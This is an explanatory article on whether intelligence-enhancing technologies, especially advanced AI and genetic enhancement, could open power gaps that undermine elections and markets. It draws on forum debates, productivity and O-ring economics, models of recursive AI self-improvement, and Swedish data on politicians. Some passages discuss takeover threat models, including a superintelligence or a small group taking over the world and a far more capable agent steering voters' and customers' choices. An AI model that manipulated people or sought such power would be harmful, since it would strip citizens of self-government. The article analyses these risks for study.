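# Intelligence-enhancing technologies, gaps in power, and whether democracy and markets could survive them

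## The argument and the terms it uses

Intelligence-enhancing technologies produce minds more capable than those of present humans. They include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), genetic enhancement, brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software) and brain implants. They have little in common as engineering, but some writers group them together because they expect each to let whoever gets slightly ahead in intelligence get far ahead in science, business and war. People of roughly similar abilities built elections and markets for one another, and these writers think both would stop working as intended once some participants were far more capable than the rest.

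A short statement of the claim appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where AI has long been discussed. It was a comment on *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, an essay by TsviBT on ways of changing the genomes that children inherit. The commenter proposed putting superintelligent AI, brain emulation and genetic engineering for IQ in a category of their own, arguing that a very small difference in intelligence leads to a very large difference in practically every sort of power, whether military, scientific, commercial or political. The commenter did not call for a ban and had not decided whether to endorse genetic engineering, but worried about an arms race in which states compete to produce the most intelligent and most loyal embryos, and in which laws protecting parents' free choice carry less weight than in peacetime. TsviBT answered that whoever develops the technology can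 make it cheap and widely available, and so make it harder for any one party to keep for itself.

A LessWrong user makes a related claim about persuasion in a thread of short notes titled *Has anyone on lesswrong thought about starting a SecureDrop server?*. The user writes that large IQ gaps would enable "hypersuasion", making it easier to scam people than to sell them anything, and that a supporter of free markets should therefore oppose human genetic engineering. The note is two sentences long and offers no evidence. Elsewhere in the thread, the user says the strongest argument against both genetic engineering and a superintelligence that obeys its creators is that a small, extremely persuasive group could take over the world.

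Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a similar view about AI alone. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that even small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones and can compound very quickly, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors. They add that the advantages of AI are unlikely to be small. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine running a billion operations a second would still get through 10⁹ / (10³ × 10²) = 10,000 times as many sequential spikes as a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as an estimate of the computation needed to fully simulate a neuron. If small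 gaps turned out to matter little, their warning about AI could still hold because the gap they expect is large, but a warning about a modest genetic advantage could not.

### Intelligence and power

Many people who write about AI define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Power, in ordinary use, is the ability to bring about what one wants, including when others resist. Under these definitions, the central claim that greater intelligence brings greater power is circular. It means that a greater ability to get what one wants brings a greater ability to get what one wants, so no fact could count against it. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the popular definition of intelligence would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

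Intelligence, or cognitive capability, can be defined without circularity as how well an agent learns, predicts, plans and solves problems across many tasks. An examiner can measure it by giving two agents the same problems, time and tools, without asking what either owns or commands. Muehlhauser (2012) suggests a more formal measure of how effectively an agent steers outcomes towards its goals over a standard range of environments, with a deduction for the resources it uses. The deduction is needed because a ruler who gets his way by using up an army has shown great power but perhaps little intelligence. Measuring intelligence separately from armies and wealth leaves open whether a gap in ability produces a gap in power between two parties (the power differential), and how steeply the power gap rises with the ability gap.

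Intelligence in this sense is still not a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of their supplement. They also grant that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that animal intelligence has many dimensions too, and humans still outclass chimpanzees by a clear, qualitative margin.

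The comparison does show that a gap can be decisive even if no single scale measures it. It gives much less support to the claim about small gaps, since the gap between the two species is not small. It also doesn't separate the effects of ability from those of organisation. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another essay from the same circle of forums, attributes human power over other animals to both greater intelligence and better coordination, and says that both also affect how much power individuals have.

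### Three kinds of power

John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of "Power"*, separates three things that the word covers.

*Dominance* is the kind of power an emperor has. Animals, including humans, form fairly consistent rankings of who backs down to whom, and an empire is one such ranking covering a territory, with one man at the top. Wentworth's example is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him and brought gifts, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs.

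*Bargaining power* is the ability to get things from others in trade. Wentworth's example is Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Systrom could buy a great deal even though he could command almost nobody. With many traders and many goods, bargaining power reduces to roughly one number, an amount of money, and in a perfectly efficient market that number would determine what a person could obtain.

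*Getting what one wants* is different again, because money cannot buy what nobody knows how to supply. During the smallpox outbreak of 1774, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he had noticed that milkmaids who caught it became immune to smallpox. Edward Jenner popularised the method twenty years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, despite his great authority and wealth. This sort of power comes in many separate varieties. Knowing how to stop smallpox, for example, does not help anyone prove a theorem.

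Greater intelligence most directly helps people get what they want, whereas elections exist to control dominance and markets distribute bargaining power. The argument about democracy and markets therefore also depends on superior problem-solving turning into money or command. It often does, as when an inventor sells a product or a rich state buys weapons. But it can fail to, as it did for Jesty, who knew what to do but had no market for his knowledge because most people could not tell the real treatment from the many fakes.

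Commenters disagreed with Wentworth about which kind of power will matter among very capable agents. Wentworth regards dominance as a crude device that evolved to spare animals dangerous fights. He says hierarchies scale badly because everything needs the attention of the person at the top, whereas markets convey the necessary information through prices. A commenter called tailcalled thinks Wentworth has this backwards, because dominance underlies defence, law and taxation, and depends more on credible threats than on any instinct to back down. Tailcalled adds that if intelligence becomes very abundant, insight will no longer be the scarce thing people need to get what they want. Nobody has observed how agents far above human ability organise themselves, so the dispute about coordination remains open. But tailcalled's emphasis on threats is more useful for thinking about the future of democracy,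 because whoever controls the police and the army can overrule an election, however efficiently everyone else trades.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* opens with a distinction from a novel by Patrick Rothfuss between inherent power, which is part of a person, and granted power, which other people lend or give. Public office is granted power, and voters can take it back. A highly capable agent that wants to rule can become strong enough not to need granted power, or it can get people to keep granting it.

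### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the claims amount to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A small gap in cognitive capability produces a large gap in power.
2. Others do not catch up before the leader has made use of the gap.
3. A much more capable agent can predict a less capable one well enough to steer its choices.
4. Democracy and markets depend on rough equality between the participants, or at least on choices that nobody else is steering.
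5. Therefore a sufficiently large gap in cognitive capability would undermine both.

In this argument, "rough equality" means that no party is so much stronger or more capable than the others that it can ignore their resistance.

Two separate arguments lead to the conclusion. In the first, which concerns strength, a leader turns a small advantage into a large one (1), keeps it long enough to use it (2), and no longer has to care whether others resist. In the second, which concerns steering (3), every institution would remain in place. Citizens would still vote and customers would still sign contracts, but the results would reflect what the more capable party wanted them to choose. Rejecting one argument does not answer the other, partly because they depend on different evidence. Military history is relevant to strength, while experiments on prediction and persuasion are relevant to steering.

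The conclusion doesn't quite match the first premise, which concerns *small* gaps, while the conclusion concerns *sufficient* ones. If only an enormous gap in ability produced a dangerous gap in power, the conclusion could still be true, but the danger would be further off. The first premise adds urgency because it implies that trouble starts when the leader is only a little ahead and nobody yet sees a reason to react.

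The premise about catching up also needs to distinguish between rivals and the public. The LessWrong commenter, who did not predict a lasting lead, described one possibility in which an American company builds something, a foreign company copies it six months later, and the pressure to move faster begins again. In that case the technology spreads between rivals, and no single state ends up above all the others. But two governments or companies could stay level with each other while both drew far ahead of the people who vote for them or buy from them. The spread of technology between rivals would protect against conquest by one of them, but it would not help voters.

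How much a six-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. If that took five years, each year would bring twenty years of progress at the old rate, and a follower six months behind would be ten years behind at that rate. The forecast is contested, but it explains how people who expect rapid copying can still worry about short leads.

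### How far each technology has come

Of the intelligence-enhancing technologies, advanced AI has come furthest. Companies sell general-purpose systems that write software and solve mathematical problems, and successive versions have improved quickly. Unlike a biologically enhanced brain, a trained AI system can run in many copies at once, and its size isn't limited by a skull.

Genetic enhancement relies on the *polygenic score*. Researchers compare the genomes of very many people, estimate how strongly each of thousands of common genetic variants is associated with a trait, and add up the estimates for an individual. A score is usually judged by the share of variance it explains, meaning how much of the difference between people in the trait it accounts for. *SRG 4*, a set of older reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a study that predicted about 2% of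 the variation in education and IQ. By 2024 the figure for IQ had passed 12%, according to TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

What matters for selection is the square root of that share, which is the correlation between score and trait. If *r* is the correlation and *s* is the number of standard deviations by which selection raises a child's score, the expected gain is

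gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × *r* × *s*,

because a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. With 12% of variance explained, *r* is about 0.35. TsviBT rounds it down to a third, assumes that future methods could raise the score by 10 standard deviations, and arrives at 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points.

Choosing among the embryos of one couple achieves far less. The standard deviation of siblings' scores is only about 0.7 of the population's. The best of ten embryos scores on average 1.54 of these smaller standard deviations above the couple's mean, so *s* is about 1.1 and the gain is between five and six points. With five embryos it is about four. These figures overstate the gain, because a score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers (part of the correlation across a population reflects family circumstances), and because many embryos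 never lead to a birth. A gain of this size would also be hard to notice amid the variation between children, since the score explains only 12% of that variation.

Getting from five points to fifty would require mastering techniques that were unproven when TsviBT wrote. One is iterated meiotic selection, which means making cultured cells go repeatedly through the division that produces sperm and eggs, and keeping the best genomes each time. TsviBT guesses that this could supply 10 standard deviations of selection for about $100,000 and a few months' work, if somebody first learns to induce that division in cells that can be cultured. The main obstacle is the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes an embryo's cells use. Laboratories could not reliably put those marks into the state that healthy development requires. The child would then take most of two decades to grow up. Editing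 the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait, but many genes have their effect before adulthood and many cells would escape the edit. TsviBT's optimistic ceiling for this approach is two or three standard deviations.

Brain emulation requires basic knowledge that neuroscientists lack. They partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know much less about the slower processes, lasting more than about five seconds, that TsviBT considers necessary for thinking. Testing whether an entire emulation works would be extremely expensive. A working emulation would be alarming for the same reasons AI is, because it could run faster than a brain and its owner could copy it and inspect every part of it. TsviBT adds that partial success might itself be a dangerous advance in AI, and that engineers' guesses about missing details could leave the emulation with distorted values.

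Brain implants had fewer than 10,000 connections in 2024, and TsviBT estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes at the time killed more neurons than they recorded from. For implants that link a brain to a computer, nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals to make the user better at thinking.

The four technologies are all meant to increase intelligence, but on very different timetables. They might also open different kinds of gaps in power. An advantage in AI can grow between one product release and the next, and it belongs to whoever controls the hardware. A genetic advantage takes a generation to arrive, and it belongs to the enhanced person, who can also vote.

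### Where the IQ scale stops

People who discuss genetic enhancement usually give the size of an intelligence gap in IQ points, which is reasonable within the ordinary range. But IQ is a ranking. Test makers give a test to a sample of the population, rank the results, and assign numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that the person did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more intelligence than someone who scored 100. The step from 130 to 145 is also not necessarily as large, in real ability, as the step from 100 to 115.

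A sample of two thousand people contains about one with an IQ above 150, so the test maker has nobody left to rank beyond that person. TsviBT's goal is to have many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which would be an IQ of 205 and a rank of one in 10¹². About eight billion people are alive, so the chance that even one of them ranks that high is below one in a hundred.

Some projections go much further. An essay in the magazine Nautilus estimates that improving all the relevant genetic variants at once would raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations, "corresponding to an IQ of over 1,000". If IQ is read as a rank within a population, only about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score 1,000, and only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. The number can therefore only be a sum of small genetic effects, which assumes that each variant adds its usual amount however many of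 the others are present. Another Nautilus essay, which puts the count at 10,000 variants, acknowledges that some of the assumptions are disputed.

In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter asked TsviBT what +9 standard deviations could mean, and TsviBT was not sure that it meant much. TsviBT guessed that genetic variants affect intelligence in several ways. Some are minor faults, and removing them helps only until none remain. Others enlarge the brain or its energy supply and might keep helping for a while beyond the human range. Others shift resources from one mental function to another, and an engineer could easily shift too much and produce something dysfunctional.

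If intelligence has only an order and no unit, the first premise, that "a small gap in intelligence produces a large gap in power", has no fixed meaning, because one can rescale intelligence to make any gap look small or large. "Small" therefore has to be defined in some other way. It could mean small compared with the differences among people now alive, or a few months' lead in development. The most useful definition is a small difference in how often two agents succeed at tasks that both can attempt, because a success rate has a unit, and one can calculate how much difference a few percentage points make over a long project.

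## How a small advantage in ability can multiply

People differ far less in simple abilities than in scientific output. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised widely used IQ tests, compared people near the top and bottom of the population on abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, and usually found a ratio of two or three to one. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that many modest differences between people multiply together in a complicated task.

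### Factors that multiply

To publish a paper in Shockley's model, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles. A commentary, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists them: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, making use of criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If *pᵢ* is the chance of clearing hurdle *i*, then

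rate of publication ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at every hurdle therefore publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much.

But 50% is a large advantage. An advantage of 10% at each hurdle gives 2.1 times the output, and 5% gives 1.5 times. The possible advantage is also limited, because nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time. A researcher who never fails publishes only 2.3 times as much as a colleague who clears each hurdle 90% of the time.

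Greater intelligence would also have to help at every hurdle. It probably helps people choose problems and recognise results, but the last two hurdles are mostly about coping with rejection. If greater intelligence improved performance at each of the other six by 50% but didn't help with these two, the ratio would fall from 25.6 to 11.4.

It is also not known whether eight is the right number of factors. When many independent factors multiply, the result tends towards a log-normal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. Shockley's records had that shape. But Zener (1970) fitted the same records very well with three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. He conceded that the samples were too small to distinguish his formula from the alternatives. With three factors, a 50% advantage in each gives only 3.4 times the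 output. More recent data have not settled the question because, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), different types of distribution often fit about equally well.

Readers of the commentary raised two other objections. The first is that early success brings grants and better jobs, which bring more success. This process (the "Matthew effect") could produce the same lopsided distribution among researchers of equal ability. The second is that collaboration makes it less damaging to be very bad at one step, which in the model ruins everything. A poor writer can find a co-author who writes well, and a group with complementary skills can match one person who is good at all eight steps.

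Even a real twenty-five-fold advantage in output does not necessarily bring twenty-five times the power. Shockley observed that the best researchers earned perhaps 50–100% more than the average while producing ten times as much or more. He concluded that laboratories should try harder to hire such people, but this pay gap also meant that most of the value these researchers added went to their employers.

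Planning can also multiply differences in ability. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay about AI slightly above human ability, describes a weak programmer who plans a project with twice as many steps as it needs and takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. If the programmer breaks the subtasks down just as clumsily, each further layer of planning doubles the time again.

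The essay illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One can find the fly's total distance by summing its ever-shorter trips as an infinite series, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which time the fly covers 15 miles. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly answered at once and, when someone asked whether he knew the trick, said he had summed the series. If the story is true, speed can make up for a clumsy method on a small problem, but it would have to make up for much more on a project with many layers.

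### Long chains of steps

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after one of its seals, called O-rings, failed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled work in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. Leaving capital aside, the expected output of a team with *n* tasks is

output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*,

where *B* is the output per task if everything goes right, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's mistakes.

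Small differences in reliability grow large over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time does so only 0.6% of the time, about a sixtieth as often. The first agent can attempt about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to half, and the second about 13.

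In Kremer's model, skilled workers also end up on teams with one another. If two workers have *q* = 0.9 and two have *q* = 0.5, two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total, while pairing like with like produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. The strong pair produces more than three times as much as the weak pair, although its members are less than twice as good. Employers therefore have a reason to keep the strong pair together. A company with a very reliable AI system could put copies of it at every step and get a perfectly matched team without recruiting anybody.

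The model assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. This is a strong assumption, plausible for surgery but not for picking fruit. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones adds to Kremer's model a second, "foolproof" kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Jones wanted to explain why differences in skill lead to only modest differences in wages within a country but enormous differences in productivity between countries. If foolproof jobs are plentiful, less skilled workers can take jobs where the skill gap lowers their wages only a little.

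The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. Suppose both agents can notice when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success. The weaker agent then fails both attempts at a step only 0.25% of the time, so it completes the chain of 100 steps 78% of the time. The stronger agent completes it 99% of the time, so its advantage shrinks from sixtyfold to about 1.3-fold. Much of what organisations do, such as testing software or checking accounts, is meant to catch and correct mistakes. This works only if somebody can recognise a mistake before it does irreversible damage.

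### When one seller can serve everyone

Markets can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in earnings. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained that this happens under two conditions. First, buyers regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent. Ten mediocre concerts do not add up to one superb concert, and a patient will usually pay far more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives. Second, one seller can serve a huge number of buyers at little extra cost, as a singer can through recordings. Before recording, even the best singer in the world could fill only one hall a night, which left plenty of work for singers who were almost as good.

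Software comes close to meeting the second condition. Suppose two AI products have the same price, and one solves 91% of customers' problems while the other solves 90%. If all customers want the better product, one percentage point decides the entire market. But the loser can cut its price, which limits the premium the leader can charge to what the extra point is worth to customers. If that is a dollar a month each, a hundred million customers would still bring the leader an extra $1.2 billion a year.

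Coming first also involves luck. Suppose two contestants' results vary at random from one contest to the next with the same standard deviation, and one contestant's average result is better by a tenth of that standard deviation. The better contestant then wins only 53% of the time. A single large prize leaves the winner much better off than the loser, but the weaker contestant wins it almost as often as the stronger.

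### Reinvesting a lead

An advantage can also grow over time if its holder uses the proceeds to increase it. At ordinary growth rates, this happens slowly. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster-growing one is only 2.6 times as large after 50 years and needs about 240 years to become a hundred times as large. If the rates were 50% and 30%, it would be more than a thousand times as large after 50 years.

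A head start alone has even less effect. If two companies grow at the same rate and one starts 10% larger, it stays 10% larger. Reinvestment widens a relative lead only if the leader grows at a faster *rate*, either because it is more capable or because size itself speeds up growth. A single number, *k*, can describe the effect of size if we assume that the amount gained per unit of time is proportional to (current level)*ᵏ*. The table shows what happens to a 10% head start by the time the follower has grown tenfold.

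| *k* | Effect of size on the growth rate | Leader's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Growth slows as the level rises | 3% |
| 1 | Growth rate stays constant | 10% |
| 1.1 | Growth speeds up slightly | 13% |
| 2 | Growth speeds up greatly | 1,000% (eleven times the follower's level) |

Most technologies have been in the first row. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, but they also use up the easy ones, so industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. In such an industry, a follower that matches the leader's effort slowly closes the gap in relative terms, even without copying anything. The argument for a runaway lead depends on a technology with *k* well above 1, and AI is the main candidate.

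### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Even if AI takes over all AI research, progress can slow if ideas get harder to find or if the research runs short of something else it needs.

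Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an AI system to a given level. It has risen quickly, with the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 falling by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find better algorithms. This loop keeps progress accelerating, even without extra staff or hardware, if each gain in capability leads to another at least as large.

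Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs have each been roughly tripling every year, which suggests that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

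They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

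A loop below the threshold still enlarges a lead, but only up to a limit. At these values, a gain of one point leads to a further 0.56 points, then another 0.32, and so on, until the total advantage levels off at about 2.3 points. An advantage of that size is useful to a company.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure of four is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research. But one published estimate they list, which counts every stage of building a model, has efficiency improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, if research inputs were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Research inputs may have been growing faster too, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal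 coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies have not published the spending data that would settle the question.

The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the current figure is probably higher. In an assessment by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In August 2025 the median expert in a study by the research organisation METR gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with the earlier ones, because a system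 could build its successor without progress accelerating.

An acceleration might also be limited to some tasks. AI systems improve most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. They could become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. This advantage would bring less political or commercial power than the same advantage across all tasks.

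Cunningham and colleagues think that if the acceleration were broad, AI companies with relatively small gaps in technical skill could end up with large gaps in capability and in power over the world. This is the first premise applied to companies. But if the loop only just exceeded the threshold, the leader would gain very little on the follower, as in the table's row for *k* = 1.1. A small gap would quickly become a large one only if the loop were much stronger than that and stayed strong.

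### Where extra ability stops helping

For any one task, the benefit of greater ability eventually levels off. Psychologists who design tests often describe this with an S-shaped curve,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)),

where *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task. If the task is three units too hard for someone, one more unit of ability raises the chance of success from 5% to 12%, which more than doubles it. If the person is already three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises it from 95% to 98%. A far more capable accountant is not much better at adding up a restaurant bill.

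This limit is weaker than it looks, because the error rate keeps falling. Raising accuracy from 95% to 98% per step removes more than half the remaining mistakes, and it raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from about 0.6% to 13%. So when accuracy levels off, extra ability is nearly useless in short tasks and in longer ones where people can easily repair mistakes, but it still matters in long tasks that allow no mistakes.

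A larger group can also make up for lower individual ability when it needs only one success. If a hundred people each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will succeed, which is better than relying on a single genius with a 50% chance. But the whole group will fail if the solution depends on an idea that none of them has, and somebody still has to recognise the correct answer.

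Each gain in intelligence can take more resources than the last. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, each extra point on the capabilities index requires the same *percentage* increase in effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms), so ten more points take nearly five times as much and thirty take about a hundred times as much. Second Thoughts also raises the possibility that humans are already close to a ceiling on some complex problems, because the number of possibilities grows too fast for any mind to do much better. Computers are vastly better than people at multiplying large numbers. They also beat the best chess players almost every time, but after enormous amounts of analysis they still mostly choose openings that people have used for decades. The essay leaves open whether engineering is more like multiplication or like chess.

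Some outcomes depend on facts that nobody has. In chaotic systems, for example, even tiny measurement errors eventually spoil a forecast. Suppose one investor picks successful start-ups 45% of the time and a more brilliant one, working from the same evidence, manages 48%. Whether a start-up succeeds may depend on a rival's secret plans or a founder's future illness, which neither investor can work out from a business plan. Over a thousand separate investments, the better investor will come out ahead about nine times in ten, but typically with only 7% more successes. For a single decision, such as whether to start a war, a difference of three percentage points will hardly be noticeable. Better spies and sensors might help far more than a better analyst would.

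The physical world also sets a pace. If a fraction *f* of a project consists of thinking and a more capable agent thinks *s* times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of work that is half thinking, and would speed up work that is nine-tenths thinking by a factor of ten. The same arithmetic applies to AI research. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing needed can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of rapid progress that stops when the process AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. Experiments are another likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in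 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

Better thinking could reduce the number of experiments needed as well as speed up the work between them. Second Thoughts suggests that superintelligent AI would speed up AI development by a factor of perhaps three if progress comes from a steady series of small results that each require routine work. If people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would support, the factor might be a thousand. The essay does not choose between these possibilities. This uncertainty matters more than exactly how fast a machine thinks, because the formula gives a low ceiling only if the slow part of the work cannot be avoided.

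Shortages of equipment also affect who gains. If laboratories have plenty of good ideas but too few computers to test them, a laboratory that owns computers but has average researchers may get further than a brilliant team without computers. The gap in power would then depend mainly on who owns the hardware.

### What counts as a small gap

Success rates have a unit, unlike IQ, but a gap between them can still be small by one measure and large by another. The agents with success rates of 99% and 95% differ by only four percentage points, but the second makes mistakes five times as often. In the O-ring arithmetic, the gap in successes starts small and becomes large, while the gap in errors is large throughout.

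Chess ratings show the problem even more clearly. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, has been rated about 2,850, and an ordinary player might be rated 1,000. Carlsen's rating is less than three times as high, but the formula gives him an advantage of about 42,000 to one. The ratio of the ratings means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

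The debate about the range of human ability has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both drawn scales that put a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, with a chimpanzee well below them and room for AI far above. Critics reply that in mathematics, chess and many other fields, an average person is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and could never make certain discoveries. Both descriptions can be accurate. Human brains share one basic design and differ little in size, and Wechsler's ratios for simple abilities are small, but output in difficult work varies enormously. If output were the product of four independent abilities, each varying by a factor of 2.5, someone at the top in all four would produce 39 times as much as someone at the bottom. A fifth such ability would raise the ratio to 98. Shockley's fiftyfold range lies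 between the two. Training also accounts for part of the variation, since few people have studied chess or mathematics seriously.

Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the similarity of human brains does not imply, as some people have inferred, that AI will pass through the human range almost instantly. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some might barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one of these might take an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car reaches two miles an hour still has most of the work to do. Less able people may likewise have a good design with faults caused by harmful mutations that evolution has not yet removed. An engineer who builds an AI as capable as such a person does not already have a better design that only needs repair.

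Grace's argument is about how hard it is to create a gap, while the first premise is about what a gap does once it exists. People can easily confuse the two when they call a gap "small". A gap could take decades of engineering to open and still look tiny next to the one between humans and chimpanzees. But a company might open a large gap in output within months by fixing one fault that held its system back. The useful measure for predicting power is the difference in results on the tasks by which people gain money or command, with each side using the tools and helpers it would have in practice.

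### When the premise holds

A small gap in ability reliably produces a large gap in output when a task is long and hard enough that the weaker side often fails, the stronger side is better at nearly every step, and mistakes are hard to notice or repair. The weaker side must also be unable to make up the difference with numbers or teamwork, and the task must not depend mainly on missing information or slow physical work. Designing a new weapon or AI system may meet these conditions, but running a restaurant does not.

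Higher output becomes power only if the capable person or company keeps the gains instead of passing them to employers or customers, and Shockley's researchers mostly did not keep them. The gap keeps widening on its own only if the gains raise the leader's growth rate above the follower's, as they would if AI research became strongly self-accelerating. Evidence up to September 2026 suggests, with a wide margin of error, that AI research had not yet reached that point.

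An individual with a modest genetic advantage would meet few of these conditions. They have the same 24 hours a day as everyone else, need colleagues, and cannot use the proceeds of one good idea to become more intelligent. A company with a slightly better AI system could meet more of them, because it can run many copies, sell to everyone at once and use the system to build the next one. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for AI than for genetic enhancement, and more plausible for organisations that own AI than for people who use it.

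## Whether more intelligent people and groups are more powerful

If small differences in intelligence usually led to large differences in power, the people who run governments and big companies would be among the most intelligent in their countries. Sweden has unusually good data for checking this. For decades the Swedish army tested almost every man at about age 18, before university or a career, and researchers can link the scores to tax records, company registers and lists of election candidates. The test gives a score from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each step is half a standard deviation. Women did not take it, so studies using these scores can compare intelligence only among men.

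### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population over six elections from 1991 to 2010. The average man scored 5.1 on a test of cognitive ability. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The gap between members of parliament and the average man is 0.84 standard deviations, or about 13 IQ points. Family background accounts for only part of the difference. The gap between politicians and their own brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, and councillors' fathers had earned about as much as other men's fathers.

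So intelligence seems to help people win office. But when Dal Bó and colleagues compared groups for 2011, the group with the most political power did not have the highest scores.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
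| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |

An army psychologist gave the leadership score after an interview, judging qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The score isn't fully independent of intelligence, because only men who had scored at least 5 on the cognitive test were interviewed, and the psychologist saw the result beforehand. Even so, the people in charge stand out more for their leadership scores than for their cognitive scores. Swedes also commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, although mayors score slightly lower.

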